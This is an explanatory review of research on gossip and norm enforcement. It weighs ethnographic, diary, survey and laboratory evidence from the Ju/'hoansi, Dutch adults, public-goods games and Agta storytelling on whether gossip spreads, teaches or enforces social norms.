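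In at least 47% of Wiessner's cases among the Ju/'hoansi, people criticised someone openly where he could hear. This contradicts Gluckman's claim that people must make open accusations behind an opponent's back and be delicate to his face. The 47% excludes the 22% of cases that involved joking, mocking or mime and the 31% in which the offender was out of earshot.

Paine's claim about withholding is harder to test, because notes of what people said do not show what they kept to themselves. McAndrew, Bell and Garcia (2007), in *Who Do We Tell and Whom Do We Tell On?*, noted that many studies had documented gossip as social control, but very few had tested whether it serves selfish interests. The Ju/'hoansi evidence is slightly better, but it comes from one people who dislike anyone who puts himself above others unusually strongly.

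### How much of everyday talk is gossip?

Researchers in industrial societies can't sit by a fire and hear the whole community, so Megan Robbins and Alexander Karan used the Electronically Activated Recorder, a portable device that switches itself on at intervals during the day. According to UC Riverside (2019), where Robbins works, they drew on five studies in which 467 people aged 18 to 58 wore the device. It recorded about 10% of their conversation, and research assistants looked for any talk about a person who wasn't there.

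Medical Xpress (2019) reported that gossip made up about 14% of conversation and that almost three-quarters of it was neutral. Negative instances outnumbered positive ones, 604 to 376. People gossiped about acquaintances 3,292 times and celebrities 369 times. On average, they gossiped for about 52 minutes a day (KAXE, 2019).

These figures imply that about 16% of the gossip was negative. If negative remarks were about as long as the others, they took up some eight minutes a day, or roughly 2% of all conversation. In an earlier study described in Foster's *Research on Gossip* (2004), Dunbar, Marriott and Duncan eavesdropped on 45 conversations in public places, sampling them every 30 seconds. About two-thirds of the talk concerned social topics, but the share of time spent on critical remarks about third parties was also small, at less than 5%. Researchers have since cited 5% as an estimate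 of how much talk is "social policing".

Eight minutes a day could be enough to teach people a good deal. It comes to almost fifty hours a year, and a child who has heard why nobody trusts the baker doesn't need to hear it again every day.

The recordings probably also understate how much people learn about norms from gossip. The assistants heard short snippets of conversations between people they didn't know, without knowing the background, so they may have counted some criticism as neutral. A neutral remark can also tell listeners about a sanction. "She's moved in with her sister" may be all that two friends need to say about a marriage that ended over an affair.

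One way round this problem is to ask people about their own gossip. Dores Cruz, Thielmann and colleagues (2021), in *Gossip and reputation in everyday life*, sent 309 Dutch adults four text messages a day for ten days. Each message linked to a survey asking whether, since the previous survey, they had given or received information about somebody who was absent or unaware of the exchange. The researchers avoided the word "gossip", which might have put people off. Of the 9,923 responses, 5,284 (just over half) described gossip.

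The participants judged 35.9% of the gossip negative, 32.6% positive and only 31.5% neutral. They may have recognised judgements that an outsider would miss, but they may also have forgotten duller conversations, since the survey asked them to recall one event from the past few hours. The two methods therefore measure different things, and the true share of neutral gossip could lie anywhere between their results.

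In 14.8% of the reports, participants said that the gossip was about someone breaking a social norm or rule. The question did not cover praise for keeping a norm or remarks from which a newcomer could infer a rule that the speakers took for granted. Dores Cruz and colleagues do not report how often the gossip included what happened to the offender afterwards, so a listener might have heard about many offences and few penalties, or about both together. The recordings and the eavesdropping study likewise show how often people talk about each other, but not how often they mention an act together with its consequence.

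Most of the Dutch gossip (74%) passed between two people, and 68% of it was face to face. Wiessner would have recorded none of those two-person conversations, so her 10% figure is hard to compare with the Dutch figures. The people gossiping also tended to be closer to each other than to their target. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants valued their relationship with the other gossiper at 71 and their relationship with the target at 48. When the gossip was about a broken norm, they valued the target about 21 points less than in other gossip. This fits the prediction of Wu and colleagues' model that people rarely report on their friends, but participants may also have come to like the target less because of the violation.

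Participants believed nearly all of the gossip they heard. They rated its truth at 6.4 out of 7 on average and said that 63% was definitely true. They were slightly more doubtful when the gossiper's interests conflicted with the target's. Hearing a story from more sources made no measurable difference, although other researchers have found that people trust gossip more when several independent sources agree. Belief may already have been too high to rise much further. Dores Cruz and colleagues had no way to check whether the gossip was accurate, so the ratings show only how much people believed it.

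Gossip was also associated with changes in how people intended to treat its target. In 335 reports, participants had heard something about the trustworthiness of a person they knew and had already rated before the study began. The more trustworthy the gossip made that person seem, the more willing participants were to help the person and the less they wanted to avoid them. Nobody observed whether participants acted on these intentions, but they are at least the first step towards a reputational sanction.

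### Telling others or telling the offender

In *Direct and indirect punishment of norm violations in daily life*, Molho, Tybur and colleagues (2020) started from offences rather than from gossip, so they could also see how often people responded in other ways. Every evening for two weeks, 257 Dutch adults reported whether anyone had done something that day that they thought was wrong, to them or to somebody else, and how they had reacted.

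Participants told someone else about the offence in 44.1% of cases, confronted the offender in 35.4% and avoided the offender in 34.8%. They could report more than one reaction. Gossip was more common than confrontation partly because participants had only heard about some of the offences and had no chance to confront anyone. When they had been present, gossip (45.9%) and confrontation (42.6%) were about equally common. In follow-up surveys one to two weeks after the events, the figures were 45.4% for gossip and 24.9% for confrontation.

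People in the Netherlands therefore often confront offenders verbally as well, but they choose when to do it. They were much more likely to confront someone who had wronged them personally, and more likely to confront people they valued or had power over. They tended to gossip if they cared less about the offender or had less power than the offender did. They also gossiped more, and confronted less, when they thought the act was morally worse. Molho and colleagues think people are weighing the chance of changing the offender's behaviour against the risk of retaliation. *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* (2026) mentions another risk, that bystanders will dislike or avoid the person who confronts the offender.

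These choices affect what a third party can learn. Someone who relies on Dutch gossip will hear relatively more about serious offences, bosses, and people the speaker doesn't care for, and less about the minor offences of friends, because people tend to raise those with the friend. If she took the gossip as a fair sample, she would think that offences were more serious than they usually are and that friends rarely committed any.

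Wiessner found that the Ju/'hoansi criticised people of high standing about twice as often as average people, and that even those of low standing did so to their faces. Influential people usually took mockery with good humour, and some made fools of themselves to show that they were no better than anyone else. A Dutch employee who mocked his manager in front of colleagues would be taking a larger risk. Whether people punish the powerful openly or in private seems to depend on how the powerful can retaliate.

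Molho and colleagues count all of these reactions as punishment but accept that their broad definition includes behaviour that did the offender no harm. Some participants who told someone else what had happened may only have wanted sympathy or advice.

### Where people think gossip is fitting

Communities also have norms about how to enforce norms, which researchers call metanorms. In *Perceptions of the appropriate response to norm violation in 57 societies*, Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2021) asked 22,863 people in 57 countries about ten scenarios, such as somebody wearing headphones at a funeral or taking too much from a common resource. Participants rated how appropriate the behaviour was, then rated four responses to it: making an angry remark, telling someone else, avoiding the offender in future and doing nothing.

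On a scale from 0 to 5, doing nothing scored 2.7 on average, an angry remark 2.6, gossip 2.4 and avoidance 2.0. Doing nothing came first in 31 countries and an angry remark in the other 26. In 17 of those 31 countries, gossip was the most acceptable sanction. Most of the scenarios involved minor offences, however, and people everywhere found gossip more fitting when they considered the offence worse. This suggests that they see gossip as a form of disapproval and not just as conversation.

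Gossip was more acceptable in richer countries, with a correlation of 0.58 between its rating and median income across 50 countries. Physical confrontation showed the opposite pattern, with a correlation of −0.67. Where people approved of gossip, they tended to disapprove of every other sanction in the survey, including avoidance, which is also non-confrontational. Part of this trade-off is an artefact, because the researchers standardised each person's ratings, so a higher score for one response meant lower scores for others. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that gossip may replace harsher sanctions as living standards rise, but they surveyed each country only once and did not observe any country changing over time.

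Approving of gossip is also different from gossiping. Where people rated gossip as more appropriate, they did say they talked to others more often about someone who had done something wrong (a correlation of 0.60). But both measures come from the same questionnaire, and the researchers recruited students and others who were easy to reach rather than representative samples. If the pattern is real, newcomers to a rich country should expect to learn more of its norms through gossip, while those who move elsewhere might see more norms enforced openly.

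### What listeners say they learned

None of these studies examined whether anyone learned a norm from what they heard. Baumeister and colleagues did, in arguing that gossip is a form of cultural learning. One of their examples is a child who plays in the street. Learning from experience could kill him, watching another child get run over is neither practical nor desirable, and an abstract rule may not impress him. So his parents tell him about a child who ran into the road and could never walk again. They don't tell the story to hurt the injured child's reputation, and it works just as well if he has never met her.

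Gossip can also teach people norms. Baumeister and colleagues cite a study of new employees at firms such as IBM and Hewlett-Packard, who learned from gossip which subjects to avoid in front of the boss. In another study they cite, people said they had learned 18% of their rules about personal relationships from gossip. One participant had learned not to date more than one man at a time after hearing others criticize a girl who did.

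Baumeister and colleagues expected most gossip to be derogatory, because stories about people who break a rule reveal it better than stories about people who keep it. A story about a man paying for his bread, for example, does not show that theft is forbidden. Later measurements did not support this prediction. Negative gossip outnumbered positive gossip in Robbins and Karan's recordings, but most gossip was neutral. In the Dutch sample, negative gossip was barely more common than positive gossip. The Ju/'hoansi criticised far more than they praised, but mostly within the offender's hearing. The failed prediction does not refute the idea that gossip teaches norms, since a person could learn most of her norms from the minority of gossip that is negative.

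Baumeister and colleagues asked 58 psychology students for the most interesting gossip they had heard in the past week, month and year, which produced 172 items. For 64% of the items, students answered clearly yes when asked whether they had learned anything they could apply to their own lives. The researchers classed 82 of the 88 lessons students wrote down as general and six as about a particular person. Fifteen per cent of the gossip was about strangers or celebrities, whom the students would hardly need to choose or avoid as partners. The worse a piece of gossip made students feel, the more likely they were to say they had learned from it.

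One lesson, "Don't cheat in school," is a rule without a penalty. Another, "Infidelity will eventually catch up with you," includes an unspecified consequence. A third, "People usually find out what you try to hide," is about the chance of getting caught. Others, such as the remark that long-distance relationships are hard to manage, have nothing to do with norms. Baumeister and colleagues counted all of these as general lessons, so the figure of 82 doesn't show how many students learned a rule, or how many learned what happens to people who break one.

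The survey probably exaggerates how often gossip teaches anything. Interesting gossip may be interesting because it contains a lesson, as Baumeister and colleagues acknowledge, and students would have forgotten most of what they heard over a year. Also, someone asked what she can apply to her own life will naturally answer with a maxim, even if she thought only about her friend's misfortune when she first heard the story. The 82 general lessons are just under half of the 172 items, a less striking figure than 82 out of 88.

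Several students said they had learned nothing they didn't already know. Baumeister and colleagues suggest that earlier gossip had taught them the same lesson. That is possible, but parents, teachers or films could also have taught it. To separate these sources, a researcher would have to know what the students believed before they heard the gossip. This survey recorded only what they said afterwards, and nobody checked whether the student who wrote "Don't drink in the dorm" had stopped drinking there.

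## Laboratory experiments on gossip

In a laboratory, researchers can decide who hears what, compare people who heard gossip with people who did not, and record what both do when money is at stake. Most of these experiments use the donation game or the public goods game, with payments of a few dollars and players who know each other only by a letter or a cartoon animal. From Besa's remark, Odi learned whom to avoid, picked up a hint of a rule, and realised that people might talk about him too. The games are very different from life in a camp, but researchers can use them to separate these effects.

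### Comments against the record

In 2007, Ralf Sommerfeld and colleagues published an experiment in which students repeatedly decided whether to give money to a partner. Before deciding, they could read a short comment someone had written about the partner. In some rounds they also saw a record of how often the partner had given or refused money.

According to Live Science's *Study: Gossip Trumps Truth*, students who saw only their partner's record of giving gave money in 62% of cases. Also seeing a favourable comment raised this to 75%, and an unfavourable one lowered it to 50%. If the comment was favourable, students gave money even to partners whose record showed no giving.

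A verdict changed how students treated a partner without telling them anything new about how often he gave. This could still be rational, because a record of refusals does not show whether the partner had refused good people or cheats, and that difference matters under all of the leading eight rules. A comment might have seemed to show which he had done. Students may also have simply cared what others thought of the partner.

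It is less clear whether gossip promotes cooperation as well as direct observation does. Sommerfeld's group found in one study that people cooperated less when they relied on gossip than when they observed each other directly, and in another that they cooperated more. *Gossip promotes cooperation only when it is pro-socially motivated* reports in its title that gossip helps only if the people spreading it mean to help others. Many experiments compare gossip with no information at all rather than with direct observation, which makes it easier for gossip to look useful.

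### Voting a player out

Feinberg, Willer and Schultz (2014), in *Gossip and Ostracism Promote Cooperation in Groups*, made that simpler comparison but added a way to act on the gossip. They ran nine sessions of 24 people, 216 in all. Everyone played three six-round versions of the public goods game in groups of four. Players had 10 points a round, worth 2.5 cents each, and the experimenters doubled whatever players contributed. Nobody met the same player twice within a version, so players could not reward or punish each other later.

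In the gossip version, each player saw what the others had paid in and could then write a note about one of them. The computer showed the note to that person's next group. In another version, the new group could also vote to exclude someone before the round began. Two votes excluded a player, who then earned nothing that round.

| Version | Average total paid in (out of 60) | Average in the first round (out of 10) | Trend over six rounds |
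|---|---|---|---|
| Basic game | 17.5 | 4.9 | fell |
| Gossip | 29.8 | 6.0 | fell |
| Gossip and exclusion | 42.9 | 6.8 | rose |

The last total is the highest even though players spent 15% of the rounds excluded and the researchers counted them as paying in nothing.

Nobody had written any notes before the first round, so the differences in contributions in that round came from participants knowing what others would be able to do. The prospect of gossip raised contributions by about a point, and the prospect of a vote raised them by almost another point. These increases are an example of the general deterrence that Molho and Wu describe.

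Gossip alone did not stop contributions from falling. Feinberg and colleagues suspect that notes about free-riders made players afraid of being exploited. A player who reads that a new groupmate contributes nothing can protect herself only by contributing less, which also hurts the other two members. A vote, by contrast, affects the free-rider directly.

Voters may also lose nothing by excluding a player. When a group shrank to three, the experimenters lowered the multiplier from 2 to 1.5, so each point still returned half a point to the person who contributed it. Suppose three players contribute all their points and the fourth would contribute none. The three end the round with 15 points each whether or not they exclude him, while he gets 25 if he plays and nothing if he is excluded. This resembles the collective punishment that Guala found in ethnographies, which takes little from the punishers.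 But voters can't be sure what the fourth player would have done. If he would have contributed 6 points, each of the others loses 3 by excluding him.

These votes lowered groups' earnings at first. Average earnings in the version with exclusion did not exceed those in the other versions until the fifth round for individuals and the sixth for whole groups.

The worse the notes about a player, the more likely his new group was to vote him out, and no group excluded its highest contributor. Excluded players contributed 2.9 points more in the round after their exclusion than in the round before it, while the others' contributions rose by only 0.3 points. Excluded players had usually contributed little, so they had more room to improve, and some might have done so without being excluded.

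The instructions told every player about the notes and the votes, so the experiment measured how people respond to a penalty they already know about, not whether gossip can teach them about it.

### Gossip compared with fines

In the gossip-versus-punishment experiment, Wu and colleagues did not let players exclude anyone. They assigned 265 Americans recruited online to one of four conditions: gossip, fines, both or neither. Over four rounds, players who could gossip contributed an average of 7.4 points out of 10, compared with 6.4 for those who could not. The difference was of borderline statistical significance (p = 0.051) and about half as large as in the experiment by Feinberg's group, where gossip raised contributions by about two points a round.

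Players who could fine each other contributed 7.2 points, compared with 6.6 for those who could not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Fines seemed to work better in the last two rounds, so four rounds may have been too few for players to learn to fear them.

The effects on earnings were clearer. Players who could gossip earned 64 points in total, compared with 56 for those who could not. Players who could fine others earned 55, compared with 65 for those who could not. The design partly explains this difference, because notes were free, while each point spent on a fine also destroyed three of the target's points.

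Higher contributions explain only about half of players' gains from gossip. Each extra point contributed creates one extra point for the group, so an extra 1.07 points a round adds about 4 points per player over four rounds, while the gain was about 8. The rest probably came from smaller losses to fines, since players fined each other less when they could also gossip. Gossip therefore partly replaced costly punishment in this experiment.

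Afterwards, players took part in a trust game in which nobody could gossip or impose fines. One player received 10 points and could send any number of them to a stranger. The experimenter tripled the points sent, and the stranger decided how many to return. Players from the gossip conditions sent 7.9 points on average and returned 40% of what they received. The others sent 6.4 and returned 32%. Gossip therefore affected how people behaved for at least a few minutes after it was no longer possible.

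Fear of gossip cannot easily explain that result, but players might have learned a norm from the notes. One note read, "This person only donated half their amount. Probably kind of a jerk." A newcomer could infer that half was not enough, which was not in the rules of the game. Wu and colleagues mention this possibility, but they also say that being able to communicate might have made players more cooperative, whatever they wrote.

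### Hearing about players one cannot see

Jolly and Chang (2021), in *Gossip drives vicarious learning and facilitates social connection*, let people chat about anything and checked whether they picked up information they could not have seen for themselves. The 954 players stayed in the same groups of six for ten rounds. In each round, a player had 100 points and chose how many to put into a common fund. The experimenters multiplied the fund by 1.5 and divided it equally, so each point returned only a quarter of a point to its contributor.

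The six players formed a ring. In half the conditions, players saw everyone's contributions, and in the other half they saw only their two neighbours' contributions. In some games, each player could also exchange two private messages per round with the person opposite, who could see the other two players hidden from her. If hidden players' contributions affected a player more in games with chat, she had probably heard about them from her partner.

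When the two hidden players paid in 10 points more on average, a player's next contribution rose by about one point more in games with chat than in games without it. Jolly and Chang overstate their case when they say that chat was the only way to learn about hidden players. Players also saw earnings after each round, and a careful player could have used these to work out how much the whole group had paid in, though not who had paid what.

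Players' opinions of each other are therefore better evidence. At the end, everyone rated on a 100-point scale how much they would like to play again with each of the others. In games with chat, a player who had contributed 10 points more per round was rated about 5 points higher by people who had never observed him. In games without chat, the difference was about 1 point.

Jolly and Chang call this vicarious learning. Players learned from their partners' experience how others had behaved. Nobody in the game could fine or exclude a free-rider, so the only penalty players could hear about was a loss of popularity.

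Players contributed 61 points on average in games with chat, compared with 51 in games without it. Contributions fell by about one point per round with chat and by three without. By the end of the games with chat, however, many players were contributing everything and many others nothing, a split that the averages do not show.

The ten points cannot all be attributed to gossip, because the treatment was chat of any kind. Messages about other players made up 22% of the total when some players were hidden and 15% when everyone could see everything. Small talk was more common in both cases. Jolly and Chang count people's talk about themselves as gossip, but under the definition that requires an absent or unaware third person, most of the messages were not gossip.

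Players contributed more in groups where they received more messages about others. This could mean that gossip made players cooperate, or that players in cooperative groups had more to say about each other.

Chatting also made people fonder of their partners. Players rated their partner at 81 if they had exchanged messages and 58 if they had not. When players could see all contributions, those who had chatted with their partner based their rating less on how much the partner had contributed. Talk gives people information about strangers, but it can also make them more forgiving towards the person they are talking to.

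### Instructions, gossip and reminders

*Norm talk and human cooperation*, by Shank and colleagues, describes a 1996 study that suggests discussing a game increases cooperation more than other friendly conversation does. Some students discussed the game before playing it, and others discussed a possible rise in tuition fees. Both sets identified with their groups about equally, but those who had discussed the game cooperated far more.

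To find out which kind of talk about the game was responsible, Shank and colleagues compared explicit instructions, such as "We should each contribute a lot to the group", with gossip from which a listener could infer the same rule, such as "Person B contributed very little and I disapprove". Players chose their messages from menus, which prevented small talk.

In the first experiment, 212 people played 31 rounds in groups of four. In each round, a player either kept 100 points or contributed them all to the group. Each contribution gave every group member, including the contributor, 30 or 40 points, depending on the condition. Players saw how many people had contributed but not who they were. After every five rounds, each player learned how one groupmate had behaved in those rounds and could send a message to another groupmate, who could then agree or disagree.

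Cooperation jumped after each exchange of messages and stayed noticeably higher for about three rounds before falling back. When contributing returned 40 points, the share of players who contributed rose from 45% just before the messages to 60% just after. When it returned 30 points, the share rose from 18% to 28%.

Nearly all of those messages combined gossip with an instruction. In a second experiment, with 208 people, some groups could send only gossip, some only instructions, some both and some neither. Both kinds of message slowed the decline in cooperation. Groups that could send only gossip cooperated most, although gossip was not clearly more effective than instructions in a later experiment.

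The two kinds of message seem to have worked differently. People told to contribute were more likely to do so if they had replied that they agreed. In groups that could only gossip, the odds that a receiver contributed in the next round were about 2.6 times as high after a message that praised a contributor or criticised a free-rider, whatever the receiver replied. Senders chose which messages to send, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the differences between conditions. Still, it makes sense that people can argue with an order more easily than with a report about someone else.

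Shank and colleagues asked 193 other people to interpret the messages on a scale from −2 to 2. Readers were about as sure that gossip with approval or disapproval implied "people should contribute" (1.53) as they were about an explicit instruction (1.57). The average rating for gossip without a judgement and no message, taken together, was −0.09. This suggests that readers needed to see approval or disapproval to find a rule in the gossip. They also thought they could learn slightly more about whom the sender disliked from gossip with a judgement than from an instruction.

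In the groups that could only gossip, praising contributors or criticising free-riders did not predict whether the sender would contribute in the next round. Senders could state the norm and apply it to others, but did not necessarily follow it themselves.

The way cooperation faded also suggests that the messages reminded people of a rule rather than teaching it. Players were unlikely to forget a newly learned rule within three rounds, but they could easily have stopped thinking about one they already knew. Everyone had also read the possible messages in the instructions, including players in groups that could not send any. Shank and colleagues add that messages may have led players to expect more of each other, and that players became less willing to contribute when the group disappointed them.

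A fourth experiment, with 256 people, tested whether players had simply been making deals. Some groups could send only conditional promises, such as offering to contribute if the other person agreed to do the same. Gossip and instructions sustained cooperation at least as well as these promises. This time, the rise in cooperation after each exchange was clear for only one round.

None of the four experiments shows someone learning an unfamiliar norm from gossip. Most adults already know that taking a share of a common fund without paying in is unfair. To test whether gossip can teach a norm, researchers would need a rule that players could not guess, such as an invented taboo, and then check whether listeners had worked it out.

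### How accurate is laboratory gossip?

Players in these games mostly told the truth. In the first two experiments by Shank and colleagues, messages tended to be more favourable when their targets had contributed more often. The correlations were 0.89 and 0.84, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

But the players had little reason to lie. They were strangers who knew each other only as Person B and Person C, so unlike the gossipers in the model of dishonest gossip, they had no relatives to protect or quarrels to settle. The figures show that people can report behaviour accurately when little depends on it, but gossip between relatives or rivals may well be less accurate.

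In *Will Any Gossip Do?*, Fonseca and Peters (2017) found more inaccuracy in repeated trust games. As Fonseca and Peters (2018) describe the procedure, an investor decided how much to send to an agent, who could return any amount. The investor then wrote a message reporting how much the agent had received and returned, which the next investor to meet that agent read before deciding how much to send.

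Some of these reports were wrong, largely because investors wanted to punish agents who had treated them badly. Such errors would mislead someone who wanted to know how badly people behave, but they do little harm to a listener who only wants to know whom to avoid, since an agent who was unfairly rated terrible probably still deserved a bad report. These distortions did not reduce trust or trustworthiness in the experiment, but both fell when the experimenters added many errors of their own.

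Fonseca and Peters give some support to theorists who found that cooperation can survive some garbled gossip. Their results also show a problem with measuring accuracy by a single figure, because reports can identify the right offenders but exaggerate the offences. Listeners may act sensibly on such reports and still end up with false beliefs.

### True notes, false impressions

Gossip can create a false picture even when every remark is true, if people talk about some kinds of behaviour more than others. In *Ironic effects of prosocial gossip in driving inaccurate social perceptions*, Grayson, Feinberg and colleagues (2025) examined this using notes that players wrote in the 2014 exclusion study. They used only notes from the first round of the gossip version, before earlier notes could influence what players wrote.

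Of the 183 notes, 117 were negative, 42 positive and 24 neutral. Yet only 21 of the 216 players, about 10%, had contributed nothing, while 56 had contributed everything. Of the 19 groups with at least one complete free-rider, 18 had notes only about free-riders. Of the 35 groups with at least one player who contributed everything, only six had notes only about such players.

Players who contributed little wrote negative notes about as readily as generous players did, so some of the critics were behaving rather like the people they criticised.

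Negative notes outnumbered positive ones by almost three to one in this game, a much wider gap than in the everyday gossip captured by Robbins and Karan's recordings and the Dutch diaries. Players in a public goods game know nothing about each other except how much they paid in, which leaves little room for neutral gossip. Each player could also write only one note. If a player wants to help the next group, it makes sense to use that note to warn them about a free-rider.

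Grayson and colleagues then recruited new people online and analysed the answers of 733 who had passed an attention check. Some read the four notes that members of one earlier group had written about each other. Others saw the amounts that members of an earlier group had contributed, and the rest received no information about any particular group. All estimated how much the earlier players had contributed on average.

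In one group, for example, the four players had contributed 7, 8, 5 and 0 points. Three of the notes reported the player who gave nothing, one of them adding "LAAAAAAAAAAAME", and the fourth praised the player who gave 8. All four notes were true, but a reader who took them to be about four different players would conclude that the average contribution was 2 points, when it was 5.

People who read notes about the players underestimated contributions by 23% on average. Their estimates were about 21% lower than those of people who had seen the numbers, and about 20% lower than those of people who had been told nothing. All three groups tended to guess too low, but people who read the notes were less accurate than people with no information, even though the notes were true. Each additional negative note in a set lowered the estimate by about 0.6 points.

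Like the stranger who finds Besa's remark sixty years later, these readers could not ask what the rest of the group had done. They seem to have treated the notes as a fair sample of the group's behavior, although the notes were mostly warnings.

Before playing a public goods game of their own, the readers predicted how much their new partners would contribute. People who had read notes predicted about the same contributions as everyone else and contributed about as much themselves, although Grayson and colleagues had expected gossip to lower both. Their predictions were slightly more pessimistic, so the study may have missed a small effect there, but the difference in contributions was close to zero.

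This may be partly because the new game gave readers no practical reason to use what they had read. Their partners were not the people in the notes, and nobody would see their contributions or write about them. In the 2014 experiment, players contributed more when others could gossip about them, even before anyone had done so. The readers in the later experiment had read real gossip but faced no threat of it, and their average contribution did not change. Grayson and colleagues also suggest that people may readily think badly of another group while giving their own the benefit of the doubt.

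Average contributions can stay the same even when people react in opposite ways. The odds of contributing all 10 points were about 59% higher among people who had read notes than among those who had seen numbers, and the odds of contributing nothing were 87% higher. Some readers may have wanted to be better than the people in the notes, while others may have followed their example. The evidence is weak, especially for the selfish reaction. The difference in the odds of contributing nothing was barely statistically significant, and people who had read notes did not differ reliably on this measure from people who had no information.

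Gossip is more likely to affect how listeners behave when they are dealing with the person it is about. In a Japanese study described in Scimex's *I heard a rumour...that kids are more likely to believe gossip*, about 100 seven-year-olds listened to puppets gossiping about someone and then decided how many stickers to give that person. A single negative report changed how many the children gave, while positive gossip did so only when several puppets agreed. Like the readers of the notes, these children gave a lot of weight to bad news, but they could also act on it immediately.

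Grayson and colleagues asked readers how much the earlier players had paid in, but not what those players disapproved of. A reader who badly misjudged how common free-riding was could still have understood what the group thought of it from a word like "LAAAAAAAAAAAME".

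## Storytelling and cooperation among hunter-gatherers

Players in the laboratory wrote notes about people they had met minutes earlier, but people in hunter-gatherer camps also talk about relatives who live days away, marriages that ended decades ago, and animals that quarrel and make up. Polly Wiessner went back to her 1974 notes on the Ju/'hoansi to see when people told such stories.

### Talk by day and by firelight

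Wiessner compared 174 conversations, each among five to fifteen people, from two camps in Botswana, according to a University of Utah release, *Firelight talk of the Kalahari Bushmen* (2014). By day, 34% of the conversations were complaints, criticism and gossip, 31% were about economic matters such as hunting, and 6% were stories. By firelight, 81% were stories, 7% were complaints, criticism and gossip, and 4% were about economic matters.

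The Ju/'hoansi mostly stopped complaining after dark, but they still gossiped under the broad definition, which includes any story about a real person who is absent, whether or not anyone disapproves of him. Most of their stories were about people the listeners knew, and night talk often concerned people who were not there.

The website Peaceful Societies describes how daytime conversations and night-time stories differed in tone. People who had discussed somebody's troubled marriage during the day might tell stories that night about marriages in the past. More than 67% of the daytime conversations about matters such as food sharing and kinship included verbal sanctions, whereas storytellers at night did not moralise or single out heroes for praise. Sometimes, though, people went on quarrelling after dark and shouted insults from one hearth to the next.

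Listeners of all ages could learn from the stories how their society worked, including the rules of marriage and kinship, the Los Angeles Times (2014) reported. They could also learn about xaro, a system of exchange in which partners, who might live 120 miles away, promised each other food and housing in hard times. A child in a small camp would see few weddings and might never have met her parents' exchange partners. In *Imagining Society*, an abstract for a talk at CARTA, a centre for research on human origins, Wiessner wrote that daily life in small bands gives no overall view of Bushman society, whereas fireside stories cover past marriages, kinship and journeys along exchange networks.

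A child could hear by day what people said to a man who hoarded meat, and by night how a marriage or partnership had turned out over many years. Some night stories must have covered offences too, since their subjects included fights over meat, murder and extramarital affairs. The percentages don't show how often storytellers also told what happened to the offender.

Wiessner called the study exploratory. Because her old notes lacked detail, she returned between 2011 and 2013 and recorded people retelling 68 stories she had first heard in the 1970s. Storytellers may have made the endings neater over those forty years. She also left out groups of fewer than five people, so these figures, like her earlier ones, exclude most private gossip.

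### Four stories from the Agta

Wiessner did not test whether people who hear such stories cooperate more. Daniel Smith, Andrea Migliano and others looked for evidence that they do in *Cooperation and the evolution of hunter-gatherer storytelling*, a study of the Agta, a people in the Philippines who live mainly by fishing, hunting and gathering. The researchers asked three elders for stories they normally told to children and each other. Over three nights, the elders told four stories, all about animals or heavenly bodies that behave like people.

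| Story | Plot | Norm that the researchers found in it |
|---|---|---|
| The sun and the moon | The male sun and the female moon fight over who will light the sky. The moon proves as strong as the sun, so one takes the day and the other the night. | Sex equality and cooperation between the sexes |
| The wild pig and the seacow | Two friends race each other for fun until the seacow injures his legs. The pig carries him to the sea, and they race again, one on land and one in the water. | Friendship and cooperation |
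| The monkey and the giant | A giant attacks anyone who goes near the river. The monkey tricks him into a cave where the animals have hidden bee and ant nests, and he dies. The monkey's friends congratulate him but remind him that an eagle could still take him. | Cooperation and social equality |
| The winged ant | An ant decides that ants without wings are not her friends. The bird, wasp, mosquito and butterfly all turn her away. The other ants take her back and call her their queen. | Social equality and group cohesion |

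Smith and colleagues write that the stories include examples of punishment for breaking norms, but these are hard to find. The giant dies, but he is an enemy of the group, not a member who broke its rules. The monkey's friends put him in his place before he has done anything wrong. Anthropologists call this a reverse dominance hierarchy, in which a group acts together to keep any member from rising above the rest. The winged ant comes closest to being punished, since her snobbery leaves her without friends for a while. But the creatures who reject her are not the ones she insulted, and the ants she did insult make her their queen, an ending that fits poorly with the story's lesson about equality.

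None of the four stories shows a group punishing one of its own members for an offence. A child could learn from them that the Agta value sharing and equality, but would learn very little about what would happen to Tano.

### Storytellers and shared rice

To find out whether camps with better storytellers were more cooperative, the researchers asked 297 people in 18 camps to name the best storytellers in their camp, with no limit on the number of names. A camp's score was the average proportion of its members who nominated each person. If people in a camp of 20 received an average of two nominations each, the camp would score 2/20, or 0.10. Scores ranged from 0.03 to 0.21.

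In the same camps, 290 adults played a game with rice, which the Agta value highly. Each player sat in private with photographs of up to ten camp-mates and received one token per photograph. A token was worth 125 grams of rice, about one meal. For every token, the player either kept the rice or chose a camp-mate to receive it. The researchers promised to keep these choices secret and handed out the rice before they left. On average, players kept 62.6% of the rice.

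Smith and colleagues then used a regression, fitting a straight line that relates the percentage of rice people kept to their camp's storytelling score. They adjusted for the size of the camp, how closely its members were related, and which of two municipalities it was in. The slope was −215.6 percentage points per unit of score, but camps' scores differed only by hundredths. For each increase of 0.01 in the score, or one percentage point more nominations, people gave away about 2.2 percentage points more of their rice.

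The highest and lowest scores are 0.18 apart, and 0.18 × 215.6 is about 39 points. If the line is right, a player with ten tokens would give away almost four more meals in the camp with the highest score than in the camp with the lowest, other things being equal. This difference is very large but also very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the slope runs from −47.8 to −383.4, so the gap between those two camps could be anywhere from 9 to 69 points, or about one to seven meals.

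### Other reasons why those camps might share more

The estimate is uncertain partly because everyone in a camp has the same storytelling score. There are only 18 scores to compare, however many people play the game, so one or two unusual camps could change the slope substantially.

The researchers also measured people's reputations as storytellers, not how many stories anyone told or heard. Their definition of storytelling included jokes and anecdotes, so some of the people named as good storytellers may have been good at telling stories about their neighbours. If so, people in high-scoring camps might have shared more because they heard more gossip or expected to be gossiped about more.

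A camp could also score highly because its members were readier to praise each other, rather than because it had many good storytellers. Its score is roughly the average number of names each member gave, divided by the size of the camp. In some camps everyone named at least one person, while in one camp 62.5% named nobody. Smith and colleagues take this variation as a sign that the camps differed in skill, but people who like their camp-mates might both name more of them as good storytellers and give them more rice. Small camps also tend to score higher, because two names per person gives a score of 0.20 in a camp of ten and only 0.05 in a camp of forty. A straight-line adjustment for camp size may not fully correct for this.

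Cooperation could also lead to more storytelling, rather than the reverse. In The Atlantic's *The Desirability of Storytellers*, Migliano said that people in a more cooperative camp might have more time and tell more fun stories, but that this would not explain why the stories are so often about cooperation rather than other happy subjects. Her argument is reasonable as an account of where the stories came from, but it doesn't explain much about the differences between camps. If the camps share a stock of stories, generous and stingy camps would have the same tales about cooperation.

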